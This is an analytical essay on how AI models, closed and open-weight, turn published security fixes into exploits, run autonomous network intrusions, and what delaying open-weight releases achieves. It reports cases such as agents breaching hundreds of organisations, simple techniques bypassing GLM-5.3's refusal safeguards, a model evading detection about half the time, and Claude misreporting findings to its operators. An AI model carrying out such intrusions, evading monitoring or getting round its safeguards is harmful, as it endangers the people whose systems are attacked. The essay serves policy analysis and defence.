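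The Windows test was harder because the models had no source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. All 21 let someone who already has a limited account on a computer take full control of it, so an attacker would first need another way in. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200. It built full exploits for eight, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a newer closed model, had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

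Xiao and colleagues compared the Windows results with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device had received the update.

If a patch reaches 90% of devices in seven days, the half-life of unpatched devices is about 2.1 days. The Cyentia Institute estimated half-lives of 36 days for Microsoft systems in general and 369 days for network devices. The table applies these half-lives to one million machines that all need the same patch.

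| Machines | Half-life | Unpatched if the exploit takes 30 days | Unpatched if the exploit takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Windows fleet | 2.1 days | about 50 | 720,000 |
| Microsoft systems in general | 36 days | 561,000 | 981,000 |
| Network devices | 369 days | 945,000 | 998,000 |

The figure of 50 is too optimistic, because devices offered a patch may not have installed it and some machines always lag behind. Even so, organisations that patch quickly lose the most from faster exploits. They could patch nearly all of their machines in time when an exploit took a month to appear, but only about a quarter when it takes a day. Network devices were already almost as exposed to slow attackers as they are to fast ones.

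For slow patchers, the bigger change may be that attackers exploit more flaws. Ezra and Zhang cite an estimate that attackers have been seen using only about 6% of published flaws. They quote Timothée Chauvin of Epoch AI, who attributes this mostly to attackers' lack of time. If he is right, exploits that take less time to build will push the share up. Deciding which patches can wait will also become harder. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group.

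### Epoch AI's tests with an open-weight model

The open-weight GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 against the complete Firefox browser. For each release, the researchers gave the model that version of the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and gave it no further help. GLM-5.3 worked out which changes were security fixes and chose which flaws to exploit.

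GLM-5.3 had to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Such a page could steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing per version. The model's providers, including Z.ai, did not block any of this work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

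The whole project cost more than $100,000, so the six successful attacks account for only about 6% of the spending. The rest included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with few resources. The model's task fits that description better than the preparation does, because the preparation took money and expertise. Some of the preparation served only the research, and a real attacker could skip it. The $1,000 is most safely read as the price of one more attack for someone who already has a working setup.

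The published fixes alone were not enough for a working attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used an upcoming fix for a memory bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. Every attack on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered this flaw independently in every attempt.

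The experiment therefore also bears on renewal, and it goes further than the benchmark results, because an open-weight model found an unknown flaw in a widely used program and used it in an exploit that worked against the complete browser. Because several attacks depended on that flaw, Mozilla could break them with one repair. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which Ament and colleagues expect to make future patch-gap attacks harder. Until then, an attacker could combine the same hidden flaw with whatever the next published fix revealed.

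Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. If that lag holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Cyber by about the middle of 2027.

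### Attacks on real systems

Criminals now automate the same work. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google's threat analysts found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The program continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. It used several leading models and others that the operator ran locally. The server also held data taken from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google had never seen attackers turn patches into exploits with no person involved. It thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch gives the model limited material to study.

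Two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, show how short the time between disclosure and attack has become. Attackers were already using them as zero-days in late August 2026. Riley reports that researchers using language models had working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, someone else set AI agents to work on the same flaws. According to Ezra and Zhang, the agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours. The campaign compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

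The outcome was different for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the language that about 70% of websites use. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before the patches, and notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Security companies expected a disaster, and by 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread success. The 35 successful attacks that one researcher had captured were all on decoy servers whose configuration made them easier to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that a break-in at a European government agency involved PHP2Shell.

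Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, speaking to SC Media UK, distinguished between many attempts, an exploit that works on one particular server, and an attack that succeeds across many configurations. Statistics that date an attack from the first attempt therefore exaggerate how quickly attackers become dangerous. PHP2Shell might still have become dangerous later. Calderone also described an unreleased exploit by the security company Trail of Bits that reportedly works on servers with standard settings.

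### Machines with and without the fix

A patch stops old exploits for a flaw from working on every machine that installs it, but it also gives a general-purpose model material for a new exploit against every machine that doesn't. Suppose attackers know 6 of a program's 100 flaws, roughly the yearly overlap RAND found, and defenders then find and fix 20, about one of which attackers already knew. Attackers who read the fixes now know of about 25 flaws they could exploit on an unpatched machine and about 5 on a patched one. They could soon have working exploits for about eight of the 19 flaws that were new to them, if they matched Mythos Preview's success rate on Firefox of eight exploits from 18 fixes.

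Skilled people could always turn a published fix into an attack, but they were few and worked slowly. Now more exploits can be ready before most users have had a chance to update. The problem also grows with the number of fixes, so Project Glasswing and similar efforts protect users who update promptly but expose those who do not. Reserving the best models for defenders does not prevent this, because even if finding a flaw takes a closed model, a weaker open-weight model may then use the published fix to locate it. Premise 4 of the cyber precedent, that each fix leaves attackers with fewer ways in, is therefore true of machines that have the fix but can be false while a machine is still waiting for it.

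### Changes to release and patching practice

Software makers can shorten the wait by releasing updates more often. Mozilla recently moved Firefox's small updates from roughly monthly to roughly weekly, and Chrome also ships updates every week. If fixes become public at random times and each one ships in the next release, a model that needs two days to build an exploit will finish an average of 13 days before a monthly release, but only 1.8 days before a weekly one. Even with weekly releases, about 70% of fixes would be public long enough to attack before they ship. The real figures are worse, because a fix does not always ship in the next release. The median wait for the fixes in Anthropic's study was 19 days. Epoch AI's six vulnerable versions all came out within about six weeks, so weekly releases did not protect them.

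Developers can close this part of the gap by keeping a fix private until the update is ready, as Ament and colleagues recommend. They also advise against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Secrecy is harder for open-source projects because volunteers work on the code in public. Nyffenegger is not sure these projects can keep fixes secret without giving up the transparency that defines them. He suggests disguising a repair as a routine clean-up or an optimisation, and making any preparatory changes well before the security release. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that a project would also have to hide that it had a problem. Once the update is out, anyone can compare it with the previous version, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

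Automatic updates shorten the rest of the gap. Firefox downloads its updates in the background, but a fix takes effect only when the user restarts the browser, which some people put off for weeks. Microsoft can install some urgent Windows patches without a restart. A company can also drop the staged rollouts that hold patches back for a week, but it then has less time to notice a patch that breaks something. The rejected patches in the AI Cyber Challenge study showed that this risk is real.

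Xiao and colleagues think that reducing the number of exploitable flaws would be a more lasting remedy. Developers can rewrite critical components in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which by design prevents most mistakes like the one in the PDF example, where data spills into memory that belongs to something else. They can also add protections that block whole classes of exploit. With one of these, the hardware shadow stack, the processor keeps a protected copy of the addresses that a program returns to after finishing a subtask, so an attacker who changes the ordinary copy cannot redirect the program. Such protections work even against undiscovered flaws, and they help machines that have not yet been patched. They do not stop mistakes in a program's logic, such as a missing check on who may see a file, and rewriting old software takes years.

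### Systems that update slowly or never

Many systems cannot use most of these remedies. Industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances often have fixed maintenance windows, contracts that forbid interruptions, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change. Epoch AI's researchers are especially worried about routers and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Ezra and Zhang describe attacks this autumn on supermarket refrigeration controllers through weaknesses that had been public for months. The controllers no longer received updates, so releasing fixes faster would not have helped.

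Even organisations that can patch are taking longer to do so. The policy group Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack has risen from 32 to 43 days. Under a new directive, federal agencies must deal first with flaws on exposed systems, flaws that attackers already use or can exploit automatically, and flaws that would give attackers the most control. This is sensible when there are too many patches to install at once, but a flaw that attackers have not yet used may become a top priority within hours.

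Nyffenegger still thinks defenders have the edge, because they can improve their code every week and regularly break attackers' chains of exploits. Ezra and Zhang expect outbreaks like WannaCry, worst on systems that are slow to update, but no general collapse of the internet. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the balance between offense and defense. Their experiment measured what an attacker could do with published fixes, not how much the same model could help Mozilla find and repair flaws before anyone else saw them.

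## Adapting to a target without a human operator

A working exploit may get an attacker into one computer. To steal a company's records, the attacker usually also has to explore the network, find the machines that hold the records and break into them. Every network is laid out differently. Premise 6 of the cyber precedent is that this work takes a skilled person, so releasing a tool adds few capable attackers. Critics of open models answer that an AI agent can now do much of this work.

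### Adaptation, autonomy and speed

A tool adapts if its next step depends on what the last one revealed. WannaCry hardly adapted. It tried the same exploit on every machine it could reach and moved on if the machine was patched. NotPetya adapted a little more, because it could also log in with passwords it found on infected machines. But its developers had programmed both methods in advance, and on a network that blocked both, the worm could not spread until somebody wrote a new version.

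An agent can look for an attack route that nobody scripted in advance. If a server rejects a password, the agent can read the error message, search for another password, or examine a neighboring server instead. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older tools, which exploit known flaws by fixed rules, with agents, which adjust to systems they have not seen before.

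Adaptation is different from speed and from autonomy, which is how much a tool can do without a person. People often confuse the three, but a tool can have any of them without the others.

| Attacker | Adapts | Needs a person during the attack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Hardly | No | Fast |
| A skilled intruder using Cobalt Strike | Yes | Yes | Slow |
| A beginner who asks a chatbot what to do after each step | Yes | Yes | Slow |
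| An agent with a goal and a set of tools | Yes | Only when it gets stuck | Usually fast |

WannaCry disrupted a third of England's NHS trusts with almost no ability to adapt. Autonomy and speed were enough because so many machines had the same flaw. Adaptation matters against networks that differ from one another, and more so in longer attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a tool has an 80% chance of completing each one. If a single failure ends the attack, the tool's chance of finishing is 0.8^32, or less than one in a thousand. If it can try up to three different routes at each step, each with the same 80% chance, it completes a step 99.2% of the time and the whole attack 77% of the time. Trying the same route three times would help much less, because whatever blocked it the first time is probably still there.

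### Results on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds cyber ranges to measure how far models get in attacks of this length. The range it has used most in public comparisons, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four separate sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

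GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. It matched the later Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models for hacking even when it was new. UK AISI can't tell from these results whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because it lost track of a long plan. This matters for forecasts because a better scaffold might help a model keep track of its plan but would help less if the model lacked the skill for a step. UK AISI thinks the scores are slightly too low because it did not tune its setup to the open-weight models.

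Some closed models have finished the range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of its ten runs, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 each did so in three. In three of ten runs, the newer version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

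The builders of The Last Ones planted its flaws and arranged them in a chain, so a way through existed. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, tests adaptation better because a model has to discover whether there is a way in at all. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network with a reviewed security design and "no intentionally planted route to compromise". *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the range with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and expected it to last for some time.

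GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. If the true success rate were under 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be below 5%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model more initial access than intended. The missing safeguards matter little for a comparison with open-weight models, whose users can remove such protections. The extra access is a bigger problem because it makes it hard to tell how often the models would succeed from the intended starting point. The absence of defenders is a bigger problem still. None of the institute's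 ranges in the open-weight comparison penalized models for setting off alarms either, so models that set them off could score as well as models that didn't.

The security company Irregular tested evading detection separately from attacking. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Almost all of the improvement was therefore in attacking. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy was hardened too, so people clearly use the word for different levels of protection.

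### Attacks in 2025

Criminals and spies were already using language models to carry out attacks in 2025, and an essay by Adkins, Evron and Schneier on Schneier on Security collects early cases. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered Russian malware that got its commands from a language model while it was running. In August Anthropic reported that it had stopped a criminal who used Claude throughout a series of break-ins, including to help choose which data to steal from each victim and how much money to demand. A fixed program could not have made those choices, because they depended on what each victim's files contained.

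In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious case, in which spies it linked to the Chinese state used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, testing for flaws and sorting stolen data. People picked the targets and approved the most important steps. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The model also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the spies had to check its findings.

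The 80 to 90% is a share of the work, and people kept most of the decisions about what the work was for. That is a good deal of autonomy, but less than on the ranges, where nobody intervened. The figure comes from Anthropic, and hardly anyone else could have produced it, because the company had the records of what its model did. Saxe points out that this record-keeping puts attackers at risk, because a developer who discovers them can see their methods and targets. A campaign run on the attackers' own computers would leave the developer no such record. Public evidence therefore probably understates what attackers do with open-weight models they run themselves.

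### ARTEX and the attacks of 2026

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer published in the summer. The user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents turns it into commands and runs them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. The engineer intended it for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

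JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints an alert from 13 November, says attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

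The security company Check Point looked at the consoles from which attackers run ARTEX. Its report, *Inside ARTEX* (2026), says attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to find flaws and break in, often with very little human involvement. Check Point sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in making them sound formidable, but Amazon reached much the same conclusion from its own investigation, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026).

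Evidence of adaptation itself is thinner, because most reports describe what the agents achieved, not how they chose each step. One exception is the FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026). The typical signs of an agent it lists include quickly changing failed requests and using passwords or keys the agent has just discovered, both of which are adaptation in the sense used here.

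Amazon also recorded an agent attacking a decoy server. In *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, Faisal (2026) reports that the agent took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes with almost no human help. The decoy offered a list of tools, and the agent picked the one that supplied credentials within 348 milliseconds of reading it. A simple script that searched for the right word could have done that as quickly, so this is evidence only of speed. The agent's later actions are better evidence of adaptation. It tested the credentials, used another kind of connection to get in, and began to map the cloud services it seemed to have reached.

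Open-weight models appear to do much of this work. The FBI found that attacker-controlled ARTEX systems mostly used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. But ARTEX connects to outside model providers, according to the FBI, so many attackers may be renting these models from a company instead of running them. The NCSC likewise attributes the low cost of the attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models. The clearest single case is still the campaign against PaperCut servers, in which the agents ran on a cheap open-weight model.

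It is less clear that these tools have created new attackers. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, which would contradict premise 6. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group known for breaking into telephone companies. According to Microsoft, the groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did. Since they were already skilled, their use of it shows that capable attackers now get more done, but not that beginners have joined them.

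In September, when nobody had yet observed a large increase in attacks, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that agents would help attackers more than defenders. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. Compared with people, the agents searched more thoroughly, worked faster and learned from their failures at once.

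### Stages, traces and detection

The Last Ones and Zero Energy test stages of an attack beyond the exploit, which has weakened the long-standing argument from defenders of openness that those stages take human skill. Some attacks also need no exploit. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, although the intrusion at Hugging Face involved unknown flaws. Patching does not protect a company against an exposed password, but changing the password does. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

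A better reply is that security software can look for behaviour that is unusual on a particular network, such as a sales account logging in to 40 servers, as well as for known exploits and attack programs. Monitoring behaviour works even when the attacker got in through a flaw that nobody knew about. This limits the damage from renewal as well as from adaptation, because a model that keeps finding new flaws still has to act inside the network, where its behaviour can be detected.

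Agents are also conspicuous at present. The NCSC describes their activity as noisy and easy to detect. The FBI's December notice mentions traffic that contains the word "artex", which an attacker would have been wise to remove. But an alert helps only if the defenders can act on it before the attacker has finished:

time to notice + time to respond < time the attack takes

If the software raises an alert after ten minutes and a person deals with it four hours later, that is soon enough to stop an intruder who needs two days, but too late to stop agents that need three hours. The FBI makes the same point about ARTEX, whose traffic may set off alarms but leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response. A company can close this gap by letting software lock suspicious accounts on its own, though this will sometimes lock out staff. Chismon does not think AI systems are reliable enough yet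 to run a defence without people.

AI agents may become harder to detect. Zhuo and colleagues predicted in February 2026 that agents would vary their methods when they meet a security measure and work through a system's normal functions, as a real employee would. Observations since then mostly contradict this, but the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. Irregular's 52% score suggests that GPT-6 Astra can already avoid detection some of the time, though a score on test exercises can't be read directly as a success rate on real networks.

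### Why minor targets become worth attacking

Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers in the past were limited mainly by the cost of skilled labour, not the cost of computing. An attacker could spend months on one valuable target or send the same generic attack to thousands of small ones, but tailoring an attack to a small target cost more than it was likely to earn. A dental practice or local school with unusual software and poor security was therefore fairly safe from attackers who would have had to study its systems first.

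If an attempt costs c and a success is worth V, the attack is profitable on average when its chance of success is higher than c/V. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, a 20-hour attack by an expert costs $2,000. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on its range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table gives the success rate at which each attempt breaks even.

| Attempt | Cost | Target worth $2,000 | Target worth $100,000 |
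|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 20 hours | $2,000 | 100% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, one run | $46 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, one run | $1.19 | 0.06% | 0.001% |

To break even on the small target, the expert would have to succeed every time, while the cheapest model could fail more than 1,600 times for each success. As Zhuo and colleagues stress, an agent therefore does not have to be good at hacking to be profitable. Computing costs still matter. With a 1% success rate against 10,000 targets worth $2,000 each, an attacker would take $200,000. The runs would cost $11,900 with DeepSeek V4-Pro but $460,000 with GLM-5.2, the stronger model, so an attacker using GLM-5.2 would lose money unless it succeeded more than twice as often.

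Neither model completed the range in these tests, so the success rates in this example apply to easier targets. The calculation also omits work that a model's price does not cover, such as negotiating with victims, laundering the money and avoiding arrest. That work could become the new limit on how many attacks are profitable. But some attackers do not pay for computing. Amazon found groups that stole keys to AI services and used them to run agents that searched for more keys.

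The FBI's observations fit the economic argument. The agency says that ARTEX is particularly good at finding supplier portals, staff applications, old services that are still running and other systems that get less attention than a company's main products. Schools made up half of the victims in the PaperCut campaign. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says that the danger comes from weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long. Organisations could tolerate these weaknesses partly because few attackers had the time to look for them.

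Supporters of open release can use the same arithmetic. If a run costs a few dollars, a school can afford to have an agent test its systems before an attacker does. But somebody at the school still has to arrange the test, understand the result and fix what it finds, however little the model costs.

### How much autonomy models have shown

The strongest result so far comes from a simulation, in which two closed models got all the way through a hardened company network without help, though they had extra access and faced no opponents. In real attacks, people still set the objective and sometimes approve important steps, while agents do most of the work in between. The number of times a person had to rescue a stuck agent would settle how autonomous these attacks are, but public reports rarely include it.

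Among open-weight models, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, yet weaker and cheaper ones have helped attackers break into hundreds of real organisations. This is probably because many real victims were easier targets than the range. They had known flaws, exposed passwords or forgotten systems, and the attackers could move on whenever a target proved too hard, whereas a model on a range has to get through the one network it is given.

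Premise 6 therefore fails first where security is poor. An open-weight model can already supply enough skill to attack such organisations at scale, even if an expert wrote the framework around it. No published work shows an open-weight model completing an intrusion alone against a well-defended network that people are monitoring, and a skilled operator probably still makes a large difference there. GLM-5.3 is stronger than the models in the institute's comparison, so its progress on The Last Ones would help indicate how long this will remain true.

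## Whether a released model can be recalled, and what delay achieves

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls the release of open weights irreversible because the developer can no longer update, monitor or withdraw the model. Premise 7 of the cyber precedent is that people can still contain a release that does more harm than expected. This premise therefore fails for open models unless defenders can contain the harm themselves, as they do with exploits.

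### Copies that nobody can reach

Nobody can recall a published exploit or a released model. But one patch stops the exploit on every machine that installs it, while no single change stops all the attacks a general model can help with. A defender can fix the flaws the model finds, replace exposed passwords and watch the network for odd behaviour, but each of these stops only some attacks, and an attacker can use the model to look for other ways in.

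After release, a developer cannot recall a model or enforce its safeguards on its own. UK AISI warns that users can remove the safeguards built into open weights. Deleting the original files would not help, because copies spread quickly. Hugging Face, which hosts GLM-5.3's weights, counted 410,074 downloads in one month, and Z.ai's model card there lists 37 compressed versions and three versions with further training. The count probably includes many repeated and automated downloads, but anyone with a surviving copy could republish the model.

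Further training can also make a published model more dangerous. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training made it much better at hacking. Few groups have the data and computing power to repeat what Z.ai did, but those that do could start from the GLM-5.2 weights, which have been public since June. A developer who judges a model safe enough to publish is therefore also predicting what other people will train it to do.

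The size of the best open models makes a weak kind of recall possible. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1,508 GB uncompressed. According to KIberblick, the smallest compressed version still needs 217 GB and loses a good deal of quality, though a computer costing a little over €10,000 can just about load a mid-sized compressed version. Most people will instead rent the model from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and turn some away. But an attacker who loses one host can move to another, and the hosts that Epoch AI used for its attacks on Firefox blocked nothing. A well-funded group can also buy the hardware and run the model itself.

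### Delay in place of a warning

Because a released model cannot be recalled, developers can only choose when to release it. Delaying release is their closest equivalent to warning a software maker before publishing a flaw.

People disagreed about this comparison when OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay before publishing a software flaw is often only about a month, and he criticised OpenAI for taking several months. EFF objected that OpenAI had no vendor to warn. That objection is weaker for a model that attacks software, because thousands of companies and volunteers could use the delay to repair their programs.

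The announcement of a powerful model warns software makers that somebody will soon be able to find flaws in their code, but it does not identify those flaws. An ordinary warning does, so the maker can start on a patch the same day. After a model announcement, someone must first run a comparable model on the code and check the results. A delay therefore helps only if defenders have access to such a model during it and enough staff to deal with what it finds.

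### Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks. The company explained in the model card that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

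In a statement quoted by traeai, Z.ai said that security partners would "first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings". It also promised to scan open-source projects for flaws if their maintainers signed up, and to offer the model for defensive work. But other customers could apparently use the model while Z.ai held back the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article written before the weights came out, lists Z.ai's subscriptions, from $18 a month, and its paid API among the ways to use the model. Holding back the weights still made a difference, since Z.ai could watch what its customers did and block them.

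Z.ai spent the two weeks testing the model's safety and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen describe three safeguards: software that screens risky requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only on a hosted service, so only the training comes with the weights. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It can enforce that on its own service, but Axios reports that the company admitted it could not control how people modify or use the published weights.

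The full weights came out on 28 August, a day after those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The licence lets anyone use, change, share, retrain and sell the larger model. Only companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before offering it to customers as a service, so the requirement affects a few cloud companies but does not restrict criminals.

The model card gives benchmark scores but no results from the safety testing, and KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the two-week hold achieved. The best available evidence is discouraging. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this comparison, but the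 difference in results is large.

### What two weeks or six months can fix

Two weeks is long enough to test a model, and perhaps to help a browser maker that ships updates every week, but it is too short to help the makers of most other software. A flaw reported through coordinated disclosure typically takes over three months to fix, so one that a partner finds on the first day of a two-week hold will usually still be unfixed when the weights are released. Ten days before the release, noze found that nearly all the flaws on Z.ai's list were still under embargo. Some may already have had fixes, but if many did not, Z.ai released a tool that could help attackers find them again.

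Longer delays help more, but users also have to install the fixes. Suppose a maker needs 100 days to fix a flaw that somebody finds on the first day of the delay. The table uses the Cyentia Institute's half-lives of 36 and 369 days to show the share of machines that would still have the flaw when the weights come out.

| Length of the hold | Days left to install the fix | Microsoft systems still exposed | Network devices still exposed |
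|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | none | 100% | 100% |
| 120 days | 20 | 68% | 96% |
| 180 days | 80 | 21% | 86% |
| 365 days | 265 | 0.6% | 61% |

The first few months of a hold do little to protect users' machines, because makers are still writing the patches. The next few months help a great deal where people patch reasonably fast. But this timing applies only to flaws found on day one. In a 180-day hold, the fix for a flaw found after day 80 usually arrives too late, and the hold doesn't help with flaws that nobody finds. Network devices stay exposed even after a year, and machines that never receive updates stay exposed however long the hold lasts.

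Project Glasswing is an example of a longer delay. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and a comparable open model came out in late August, which gave defenders a little under five months. By late May, few of the findings that Anthropic had passed to open-source projects had a confirmed patch, which fits the assumption that repairs take months. Defenders can also lose time to politics. In June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

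A developer can use a delay to prepare defenses even without knowing of any specific flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest preparing defensive tools and advice and publishing them first, which would give the release what they call a defensive bias. For a model like GLM-5.3, this could mean a ready-made tool that small projects can use to scan their own code, or a description of the traces the model leaves in a network. This might be the best use of a short delay, because it doesn't depend on every software maker finishing its patches in time.

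### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders also get an unplanned delay, because open-weight models take time to catch up with closed ones. UK AISI describes this lag as preparation time for those who can use the best closed models. Several groups have tried to measure the lag.

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate rests mostly on 70 short hacking tasks, which range from ones suited to someone with a technical background and little security experience to ones for specialists with more than ten years of it. Each model got five attempts per task. The institute matched each open model to a closed one with about the same success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026,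 did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released almost seven months before it.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and, like UK AISI, found that its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. The agreement is reassuring about that one model, but UK AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which partly answers that question.

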